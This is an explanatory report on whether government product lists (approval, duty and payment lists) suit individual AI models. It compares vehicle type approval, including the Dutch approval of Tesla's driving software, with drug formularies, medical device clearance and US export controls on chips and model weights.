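# Government approval lists for individual AI models

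## What a government product list does

Many laws rely on an official list of products, kept by a legislature or an agency. What a company may or must do with a product depends on whether it is on the list. Governments keep such lists for vehicles, medicines, food ingredients, exports and narcotic drugs, and some now have them for artificial intelligence (AI). China keeps a register of generative AI services. The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of AI models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

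AI models fit such lists less easily than cars or sweeteners do, because developers change the models every few weeks, often without changing their names. This raises the questions of whether listing individual models suits AI at all, and what evidence an authority should see before it adds one.

### Permission, duty and payment

Product lists differ most in what happens to a product that is missing from them.

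A permission list bans any product that is not on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015) sets up such a list for novel foods, meaning foods that people in the Union did not eat to any significant degree before 15 May 1997. Companies may sell a novel food only if it is on the list, and only under the conditions in its entry. A 2026 US executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models, is much weaker. It offers a voluntary 30-day review with no power to block a launch, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). As of September, the White House had still not published the testing framework for the review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

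A duty list has the opposite default from a permission list, placing duties or restrictions only on the products it names. Export control lists and the AI Act's list of models with systemic risk are duty lists. Because being listed is a burden, companies have a reason to stay off a duty list, whereas they try to get onto a permission list.

A payment list names the products that a public body or an insurer will pay for. A patient can still legally buy a medicine that is missing from a health insurer's list, but must pay for it themselves. For an expensive product, this can have nearly the same effect as a ban. One product can be on all three kinds of list. A strong painkiller, for example, may need approval before sale, be subject to special storage rules as a controlled drug, and depend on an insurer's list for most of its buyers.

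### Entries that create a legal effect and entries that record one

Lawyers also distinguish constitutive lists, which create a legal effect by naming the product, from declaratory lists, which record an effect that a general rule has already produced. The glossary page *Declaratory Entry* illustrates the difference with the commercial register. A power of attorney takes effect when someone grants it, and the register only makes it public, but a new limited company needs the entry to come into existence. The Swiss *Federal Act of 20 December 1968 on Administrative Procedure*, printed in English by droit-bilingue.ch, makes a similar distinction in general administrative law between decisions that establish, change or withdraw rights and duties and decisions that only find that they exist.

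Under the AI Act, a model can be classed as having systemic risk either by meeting a condition or by a decision of the European Commission. *Article 52*, in the Commission's edition of the Act as of July 2026, requires a developer whose model has capabilities above the Act's threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks. Such a model has the status because it meets the condition, whether or not it has been listed. The Commission can also designate a model, in which case its decision creates the status. The published list covers both kinds of model. Because a model may carry the duties for weeks before it is listed, absence from this list proves little, whereas absence from the novel foods list is conclusive.

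### Two alternatives to a list

Instead of naming products, a government can use a threshold rule, which covers every product above a stated measure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. A much lower figure, 10^23, helps determine whether something is a general-purpose AI model, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this is not an absolute rule. Besides training compute, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers development cost, a model's score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users.

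A threshold covers a new product as soon as the product crosses it, even if no official has noticed, but the quantity it measures can become a poor guide to danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Thresholds drafted before these models existed would have missed some that were plainly at the frontier. A list can complement a threshold by naming the models it misses, as the Commission can do through its power to designate.

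The other alternative is a developer licence, which attaches permission to the company. The authority examines how the company works, and a licensed developer may release any number of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours rules for companies over rules for models, partly because future models may keep learning, so that their contents change too quickly to describe. However, a licence is no evidence about any particular model, since a careful company can still release a bad one.

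### The four choices behind every list

Whoever writes a list has to decide what one entry covers, what evidence a product needs to be listed, which changes to a listed product require a new review, and how to remove a product. European food law has rules on all four for products much simpler than AI.

The unit of listing, or what one entry covers, can vary within a single list. Entries for novel foods are normally generic, according to the European Commission's *About the Union list*. Once a food is listed, any company may sell it if it meets the specification. But an applicant who paid for new safety studies can ask to have that data protected. If the request is granted, the entry names the applicant for five years, and during that time only that company may sell the food, unless a rival wins approval with its own data or gets the applicant's consent.

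The evidence for a novel food includes its composition, its production process and scientific proof that it poses no safety risk. The European Union gives its food safety authority nine months for an opinion and the Commission another seven to submit a draft decision, and both periods can be extended. Traditional foods from other countries qualify for a simpler process if people there have eaten them for at least 25 years. They go on the list unless officials object within four months. No AI model has a 25-year record. The AI Act's duty list places the burden of proof differently. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission must reject the argument if it is poorly supported.

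If a maker significantly changes the production method or starting materials of an approved food additive, or its particle size, British law treats the result as a different additive, which needs a new entry or an amended specification before sale (*Domestic Lists of Approved Food Additives*, 2020). This applies even if the name on the label stays the same. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008) gives the example of a maker switching from extracting a substance from a plant to producing it by fermentation with a micro-organism.

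Sellers of a novel food must immediately report new information that might affect its safety assessment, and the Commission can remove the food from the list or tighten its conditions. A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the AI Act can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again, and the model may be off the market by then.

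### What an AI model consists of

Each of the four choices presupposes that an official can tell one product from another. With AI models this takes some care.

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer first sets them in a large pre-training run on text and other data, then adjusts them in later training that shapes the model into an assistant. The US developer Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a *System Card* (2026), which describes both stages. The card also mentions "snapshots", copies of the model from various points in training, and a variant without safeguards that testers use.

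Around the weights sit several things that also change what the user gets:

- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before each conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A test of the bare model and a test of the product can thus give different answers.
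- Settings control, among other things, how long a model works on a problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two thinking-time levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 and by mistake lowered a third, which it restored on 4 February. No change rule that relies on developers' reports could have caught that slip before OpenAI did.
- Safeguards often take the form of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering.
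- Tools let a model search the web or run programs. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations that pair existing models with software for clinical questions and an index of medical sources, as its *Changelog* records.

Claude Fable 5 shows that the system behind a product name can change while the name stays the same. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a classifier blocks a request. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models so that it also hands them to an Opus model, as recorded in the changelog of the *System Card* (2026) for the two models. On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer handovers on biology questions, and by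 then the fallback model was Opus 5. A customer using "Claude Fable 5" could have had the same question about a lab result answered by Opus 4.8 in June and by Fable itself in August.

Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model currently serves paying ChatGPT users, and the company updates it regularly. Developers who need stable behaviour can often choose a fixed snapshot, which OpenAI's *chat-latest* describes as a way to lock in one version. One set of weights can also have two names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards.

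A version is one fixed state of a model, including its weights and the settings that shape its behaviour, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions. A model family is the set of versions that descend from the same large pre-training run. European guidelines come close to making the family the legal unit. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of that run, and everything the original developer does afterwards belongs to the same model. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing effort, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

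The amount of compute used to modify a model is a doubtful guide to how much the model has changed. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), mentions institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities through extra training, using modest data and far less than a third of the compute. Under the additives rule, a model changed this way would probably count as a new product.

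### One update under each list

Suppose a company sells a model named Larch and updates it every six weeks. Version 1 is on every relevant list, and each entry covers one version. The company then learns that version 1 gives dangerous advice to people in distress during long conversations. It trains version 2, which fixes the fault and also writes better code. OpenAI made a similar repair in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more reliably without changing the model's name.

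Under a permission list, the company must hold version 2 back until the authority has reviewed it. If the authority took as long as European food law allows for a novel food, nine months and then seven, the company would have eleven more versions ready before there was a draft decision on version 2. Meanwhile, users would still have version 1 with its fault. Even with a fast lane for safety repairs, someone would have to check version 2, because it also writes better code, which may make it better at attacking computers.

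The delay can also have benefits. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A review before release might have caught the problem before it reached users, but it might also have missed it, since the problem came to light only in live use.

A slow duty list lets the company release the repair without delay, but version 2 is then free of the duties that bind version 1, such as outside testing or incident reports, until the authority names it. If the procedure takes three months, the authority would add version 2 about a week after the company had released version 4. A declaratory list avoids this gap because the general rule binds version 2 from its first day, and only the printed list is out of date.

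A hospital might use Larch with an insurer that pays only for version 1. Version 2 is legal, but the hospital would have to buy it from its own budget, so it keeps using the faulty version for as long as the company offers it. The company may not offer it for long. When OpenAI retired two older models from ChatGPT in 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. If the insurer took longer than the notice period to update its list, the hospital would have no version it could claim for.

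Much of this changes if an entry covers the whole Larch family, because a wider entry makes a permission list laxer and a duty list stricter. Under the permission list, version 2 then reaches users at once and the insurer pays for it, but the same would be true of a worse version 3. Under the duty list, every duty applies to version 2 from the day of release, and also to a later, harmless version until the company gets the entry removed.

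## Legal texts: vehicle type approval, drug formularies and medical software

Cars and medical devices now get software updates after sale, and the laws on both set rules for which updates need a new review. Unlike the authorities that approve products for sale, public health insurers also want proof that a product works better, or costs less, than what patients already use.

### Vehicle types and their software

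*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) bars carmakers from selling a new model in the European Union until an approval authority in one member state has certified its type. The maker submits technical documents to the authority, and a testing body checks sample vehicles and parts against separate rules on brakes, lights, emissions and much else. If they pass, the authority issues a certificate that every other member state must accept. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for whole vehicles and components, so product-by-product approval can run at high volume, at least where the tests are set in advance.

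Vehicle type approval lists cars by type, variant and version. Cars of one type share a manufacturer and the essential structure of the body. A type divides into variants, which differ in features such as body style, power source or driven axles. A variant divides into versions, which differ in engine size, maximum weight and similar details. "Version" here means a configuration that a buyer can order, not the state of the car's software.

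Before it grants an approval, the authority also checks "conformity of production", meaning that the factory can keep building cars that match the tested sample. It continues to check after approval, and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with each car. These checks are needed because a factory's cars can gradually come to differ from the tested sample. Software copies exactly, so an AI developer could easily prove that two servers run identical weights. It would be harder to show which weights, settings and safeguards a given customer got on a given day.

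The maker must tell the authority without delay about any change to the details on file. If the change needs no further tests and leaves the certificate accurate, the authority only revises the file. If the change needs further tests or alters what the certificate states, the authority extends the approval. A change too large for an extension requires a new approval. An approval ends when the maker permanently stops production, when stricter rules replace the ones it was granted under, or when the authority withdraws it.

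Two United Nations regulations, which the European Union applies to new cars, adapt this system to software. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that UN Regulation 155 covers protection against cyberattack and Regulation 156 covers updates. Each requires two approvals, one for the company's management system, which works like a developer licence, and one for the vehicle type, which works like an entry on a product list. An inspector therefore examines how the carmaker prepares, checks and records its updates before examining any particular car. The certificate for the update system lasts at most three years before it needs an extension, according to a presentation by the engineering firm Intecs Solutions (2021).

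UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires carmakers to assess and record whether each of their software updates affects an approved system, adds or switches on a function that was absent at approval, or affects anything else the car needs to run safely. Suppose a carmaker plans three updates. The first changes the look of the music player, which the carmaker only has to record. The second fixes a software crash in lane-keeping without changing how the car steers, so the carmaker notes why the old test results still hold. The third lets lane-keeping work at higher speeds than the approval documents state, so the carmaker must apply for an extension of the approval before sending it out.

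A software identification number, the RXSWIN, links a car's software to its type approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. According to the software company itemis, the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions each number covers. The number has to change only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same number can run different code if the maker has judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. An inspector can tell from the number which approval applies, but needs the maker's records to identify the software versions.

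Regulators are still arguing about how much of this to report. One working document from the UN talks, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposes dropping a requirement to declare software versions each time they change. In May 2026 the same talks had not settled how to number approvals for software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Dutch government letter to parliament, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, said that wireless updates can change a whole series of vehicles overnight and that the approval system was not built for that.

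### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which RDW approved on 10 April 2026, is the hardest test of these rules so far. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road and can take over at once. Despite the name, it is a driver assistance system, and the driver remains responsible.

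UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, covered only part of what the software does. For the rest, RDW used Article 39 of the vehicle regulation, which lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no harmonised rules yet, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. The applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The first approval is provisional and valid only in the country that grants it, though other member states can recognise it.

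An exception of this kind is supposed to be temporary. The *Kamerbrief voortgang voertuigautomatisering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch transport ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat), says that regulators must update the general rules after granting one. They did so after BMW and Ford got exceptions for advanced driver assistance in 2024, and since September 2025 a general UN rule has allowed hands-free driving on motorways. Listing single products thus gave regulators time to write a rule for everyone. However, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), by the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), says that the functions of Tesla's software seem to go beyond even the next set of amendments.

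The approval began with software version 2026.3.6, according to Readit's *The Netherlands Becomes First European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW stresses that Tesla's European and American software differ and warns against comparing them one to one. Both used the brand name "FSD", so a Dutch buyer who had watched American videos of it had seen a different product.

Tesla's submission rested on 1.6 million kilometres of driving in the EU, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios, Electrek (2026) reported. It also documented compliance with more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing by RDW itself, during an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. By then, the distance driven in Europe had reached 1.8 million kilometres. RDW's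 data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics, which compared test cars using the software with recent Teslas that lacked it.

That is a better comparison than one with the average car, which is older and has fewer safety features, but it doesn't show whether the people in the test cars drove like ordinary owners. RDW also weakened its conclusion. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June it called it "at least as safe", which takes less evidence to support.

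Outsiders cannot check either claim. ETSC asked RDW to publish its evidence, including how hands-off driving affects reaction times and whether the system notices that a driver is holding a phone. RDW answered in general terms that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. Reuters later obtained emails in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator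 to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). The emails do not establish that RDW gave in. But a carmaker can choose which national authority to apply to, and authorities that charge for their work have some reason to keep their customers.

RDW's best new evidence came from use. By about mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven some 24 million kilometres with the software available and without "any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones. If an event has not happened in 24 million kilometres, a standard statistical rule puts its true rate, with 95% confidence, below about one per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes in the Netherlands are many times rarer than that, so the software could be considerably worse than a human driver and still have this record.

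Tesla must clear any significant software update with RDW beforehand, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). For now, RDW also requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly.

The first well-documented change came in November. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved Tesla's request to let drivers set the software to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. The margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the product was renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026), RDW found that the changes had no harmful effect on how the system drives and that the approval did not need amending. RDW informed the nine other member states that had accepted its decision. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*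 (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW validated further limits on 16 November, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

RDW reviewed the new software and left the approval unchanged because the original conditions still held, so the entry stayed in force after the original version was replaced. That is easy to defend when a change only narrows what drivers can do. A retrained driving network would be a harder case, since it might stay within every stated limit and still behave differently at a junction.

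A committee of member states could vote on Union-wide approval of Tesla's software on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, as Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) explains. Germany had offered its support if Tesla changed the name and capped the speed margin at 10%, and Tesla did both. If the committee rejects the software, the Dutch approval and the national approvals that depend on it will lapse after six months, Denmark's road authority told Just Auto. Ten states had allowed the software by early November, and Finland joined them on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). All of these approvals rely on the Dutch authority's assessment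 of a confidential file.

### Australia's list of subsidised medicines

A formulary is a payment list for medicines. Under Australia's, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, patients pay a capped amount for a listed medicine and the government pays the rest.

The company has to convince two bodies. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medicines regulator, decides whether the product is safe and effective enough for sale. The Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee considers whether the public should pay for it. A company can start the second review before the first has finished, but the medicine cannot be listed until the regulator has registered it. Under the National Health Act 1953, the health minister cannot add a new medicine unless the committee recommends it, but may reject one that it recommends.

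The committee's main question is what the new medicine would replace. The company has to name a comparator, usually the treatment that doctors would prescribe less often if the new one were subsidised, and say whether its product is better, no worse or worse. If it claims "no worse" and the trials support this, it can generally expect no higher price than the comparator's. If it claims "better", it can ask for more but must show what benefit the extra money buys. Health economists usually measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. A drug that costs 4,000 dollars more per patient and adds a tenth of such a year costs 40,000 dollars per quality-adjusted year gained. Under the Act, the committee cannot recommend a medicine that is substantially more expensive than the alternative unless it is significantly more effective or less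 toxic for at least some patients.

A formulary entry gives the drug's ingredient, form, strength and brand, the quantity a doctor may prescribe, and often the patients who qualify. So the same tablet can be subsidised for one disease and full price for another. To add a disease or a group of patients, the company makes a new submission, and the amount of evidence required depends on the size of the change. The medicines regulator handles changes such as a new factory or tablet coating, which normally don't affect the subsidy.

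Competing brands of a listed drug can join a formulary more easily, because the maker of a generic need not argue its cost-effectiveness again if the regulator accepts it as equivalent. The usual test compares how much of the drug reaches the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products must lie between 80% and 125%. Because both products have the same active ingredient, the amount in the blood can stand in for nearly everything else the drug does. No comparable test exists for AI models. Two versions of a model with the same score on a medical exam can respond differently to a patient who is confused or suicidal.

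A company can ask to leave the scheme, and the minister can remove a medicine after taking the committee's advice. The committee can also recommend a lower price or a tighter restriction when new evidence comes in.

### Germany's directory of health apps

Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe apps from a directory of digital health applications (DiGA in German), and the public insurers that cover most of the population must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices keeps the directory under section 139e of Book V of the Social Code. Typical apps offer exercises for back pain or a course of therapy for insomnia.

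As in Australia, the app must first be cleared for sale, which here means having the European safety mark for medical devices in a low or middle risk class. The institute then has three months from a complete application to check the app's safety, quality and data protection, and whether it has a "positive healthcare effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their care, such as sticking to a treatment. The developer normally needs a study comparing patients who use the app with patients who do not.

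A developer without such a study can apply for provisional entry. It must submit early data that make a benefit plausible and a plan for a study by an independent institution. Insurers then pay for up to twelve months while the study runs, and the institute can allow up to twelve more if proof seems likely to arrive. If the study fails, the app leaves the directory, as several have. The developer can reapply only after at least a year and with new evidence, and cannot have a second provisional entry.

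The deadline makes this arrangement defensible. Insurers cover an unproven product, but only for a limited time and in exchange for a study that might never have happened otherwise. But a year is a long time in AI development. A model that changes every six weeks would go through eight or nine versions during the trial. The developer could freeze the app until the study ends and leave known faults in place, or keep updating it and get evidence about a mixture of versions, most of which nobody uses any more.

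Once an app is listed, its developer must notify the institute without delay of any significant change. A change is significant if it affects the basis for the listing, including safety, data protection, the intended patients and the evidence of benefit. Extending an app for adults to teenagers would qualify, but a new colour scheme would not. The institute has three months to decide whether to adjust the entry or remove the app. As with car software, the developer is the first to judge whether a change is significant.

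The duty to report changes is hard to apply to an app built on another company's language model. Suppose a therapy app sends its conversations to a model that its supplier updates every month under the same name. The app's own code stays the same, and its developer, who must report changes, may not notice that the advice has changed. To cover such apps, the rules for an approval list would have to require developers to use a fixed model version or suppliers to announce changes.

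### Clearance by comparison in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices by comparing them with older ones. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker names a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and argues that its product is substantially equivalent. The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it.

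To count as equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A program that marks possible fractures on X-rays could reach the market by performing as well as an earlier fracture program on a set of test images, even if its neural network had a different design. If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category, and the device can then serve as the predicate for others. High-risk devices generally need full approval with their own clinical evidence.

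Clearance by comparison is fast because it relies on earlier reviews, so its quality depends on theirs. If the first device in a line had weak evidence, its successors may inherit the weakness, and small permitted losses can add up over successive versions. The law rules out a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded, but it still allows some predicates with poor records.

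The maker of a device already on sale needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance applies this rule to software. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to bring the device back to its cleared specification, usually needs no new application. The maker must apply if a change creates a new risk of serious harm or could significantly alter clinical performance. In other cases, the maker decides whether to apply and keeps a written justification on file, which the FDA may first see at an inspection.

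Clearance has no expiry date, so a product can keep its clearance after it is no longer sold. The FDA can order a recall or, rarely, ban a type of device. It also publishes a list of AI-enabled devices. The list is declaratory, because each device's permission comes from its own authorisation.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining an AI device on new data almost always changes its clinical performance at least slightly, so under the ordinary rule each retraining could require a new clearance. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Act, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application.

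In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for three parts in a plan for modifications. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends, and "improve the model" would be too vague an entry. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how one change might interfere with another. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

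For example, the maker of a program that looks for lung nodules on scans from one manufacturer's machines might plan to retrain it on scans from a second manufacturer, and promise that it will not get noticeably worse on the first. The plan sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance at which the new version still counts as no worse, of two percentage points. The cleared version finds 92% of the nodules in a protected test set, and the retrained one finds 91.5%. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6, the update passes. With fewer test scans, the same half-point loss might have an interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 1.7, and the update would fail because a loss larger than the margin remains plausible.

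If an update fails or the maker departs from the protocol, the plan does not permit the update's release. The FDA can require the maker to give notice if the device stops working as planned. Under Section 515C, a later applicant can use only the originally cleared version as a predicate for comparison, not a version changed under the plan. This ties each later clearance to a version the FDA has examined. Within one maker's plan, updates stay tied to that version only if each must match it rather than just the previous update.

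The European Union's AI Act applies this idea to AI in high-risk uses. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not require a new conformity assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

It is doubtful how far such plans could extend to general-purpose models. The nodule program does one task, so a test set can cover most of what matters. A plan for Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, could have set a pass mark for conversations about distress, but it would have covered the same update's gain in coding only if someone had foreseen it. A workable plan for a general model would need limits on dangerous abilities, minimum standards for useful ones, and a rule that any unexpected gain stops the release until someone has examined it.

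### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Unit of listing | Evidence for entry | Change rule | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle type approval | Type, divided into variants and versions | Tests against fixed technical rules; checks on production and on update management | Maker assesses each software update; authority revises, extends or requires a new approval | End of production, stricter rules or withdrawal |
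| EU exception for new vehicle technology (Tesla) | A system in stated vehicles, valid at first in one country | Proof of at least equivalent safety, from the maker's data and the authority's own tests | Maker clears significant updates with the authority beforehand | Lapses six months after a rejection at EU level |
| Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme | Ingredient, form, strength and brand, often for stated patients | Registration for sale, then benefit and cost against a comparator | New submission for new uses or patients; easier entry for equivalent brands | Company's request, or minister's decision after advice |
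| Germany's health app directory | One app for stated patients | Safety mark, data protection and a comparative study, which may follow a provisional entry | Developer reports significant changes; institute has three months to decide | Developer's request, failed or late proof, or a change that undermines the listing |
| US clearance by comparison | One device for a stated intended use | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | New clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No expiry; recall or, rarely, a ban |
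| US clearance with a change control plan | One device and its planned future changes | As above, plus a list of changes, a test protocol and an impact assessment | No new application for changes that follow the plan; a new one for significant changes outside it | As above; a failed update stays unreleased |

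## Legal texts: export control lists and controlled drug schedules

Makers of cars and medicines try to get their products listed, but a maker whose product falls under export controls or drug laws may prefer to alter it until it no longer matches the listed description. Officials have responded with broader descriptions and faster procedures, and both can make it harder for a company to know which rules apply to its product.

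### How the Commerce Control List describes a product

The US Commerce Control List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is a duty list of goods, software and technical information with both military and civilian uses. Every entry has a five-character code. The first digit gives the field, such as electronics or computers, and the letter after it gives the kind of item: A for equipment, B for test and production gear, C for materials, D for software and E for "technology", meaning technical information.

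Exporters classify their own products. Under the order of review in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 774*, they first check whether another agency controls the item, for instance as a weapon. If not, they compare it with the entries on the Commerce list. A product that matches no entry usually needs no licence, unless the buyer, destination or intended use is restricted.

Most entries describe a product by technical parameters rather than brand names. In October 2022, BIS restricted chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia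 soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast but had connections of 400 gigabytes a second.

A year later BIS dropped the connection test and set lower limits that also depended on the chip's area. The limit for a chip the size of the H20, Nvidia's next product for China, was 2,400, and the H20 scored 148 × 16 = 2,368. Exporters can use simple arithmetic to check a chip against an entry like this, and engineers can use the same arithmetic to design around it.

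Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on a common list of sensitive goods and then change their national lists to match. This keeps exporters in one country from losing sales to rivals in another, but the process is slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) put changes into American law more than a year after the governments agreed on them. BIS can also act alone, as it did with the chips.

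### Temporary entries and letters to single companies

In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a holding category, 0Y521, for products that warrant control but fit no existing entry. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations EAR Export Control Classification Number 0Y521* (2012) gives emerging technologies as an example. The Y stands for any of five letters, so software goes under 0D521. To qualify, a product must give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or there must be foreign policy reasons to control it. BIS restated this test in 2018. The Departments of Defense and State must also agree.

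BIS adds an entry by publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and need not wait for other countries. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* summed up the method as "Control First, Ponder Later". An entry lasts one year, and BIS can normally renew it for two more if the United States has proposed a permanent control to the relevant international group. If nothing replaces the entry, the product becomes unlisted again.

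The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* allows an entry to identify a product by model number or by a broader description that need not be specific to one company. BIS could therefore use the category to list one named AI model or every model with a certain ability. In January 2020 it used the category for a narrow kind of AI, software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The entry covered only software with a graphical interface for picking out sample objects, not programs that did the same work from typed commands. The software also had to meet several other conditions, such as correcting the samples for scale and colour.

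BIS can act faster still by sending an is-informed letter. The Export Administration Regulations, which contain the Commerce list, let it tell a company this way that specified exports now need a licence because of who might use them or for what. One provision, section 744.22(b), concerns the risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It covers any item subject to the regulations, even one without its own entry on the list. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments first. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action.

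Nvidia told its investors about two such letters. The first, in August 2022, covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any future Nvidia chip with roughly the A100's performance or better. BIS turned it into a general rule six weeks later. The second, in April 2025, covered the H20, which fell just under the published limit, and any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Each letter named a product and described its likely successors, which blocked the obvious redesign. But a rival with a similar chip isn't bound until it gets its own letter, and may not know that the limit has changed.

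In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent such a letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could later publish a 0Y521 entry, once it has identified the technical parameters that concern it. All developers would then know the limit, but they could also design their models to avoid it.

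### The 2025 entry for model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models, to the US export control list. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and only if the developer had not published the weights. Exporting these weights required a licence for nearly every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the same rule also limited exports of the large groups of chips needed to train such models.

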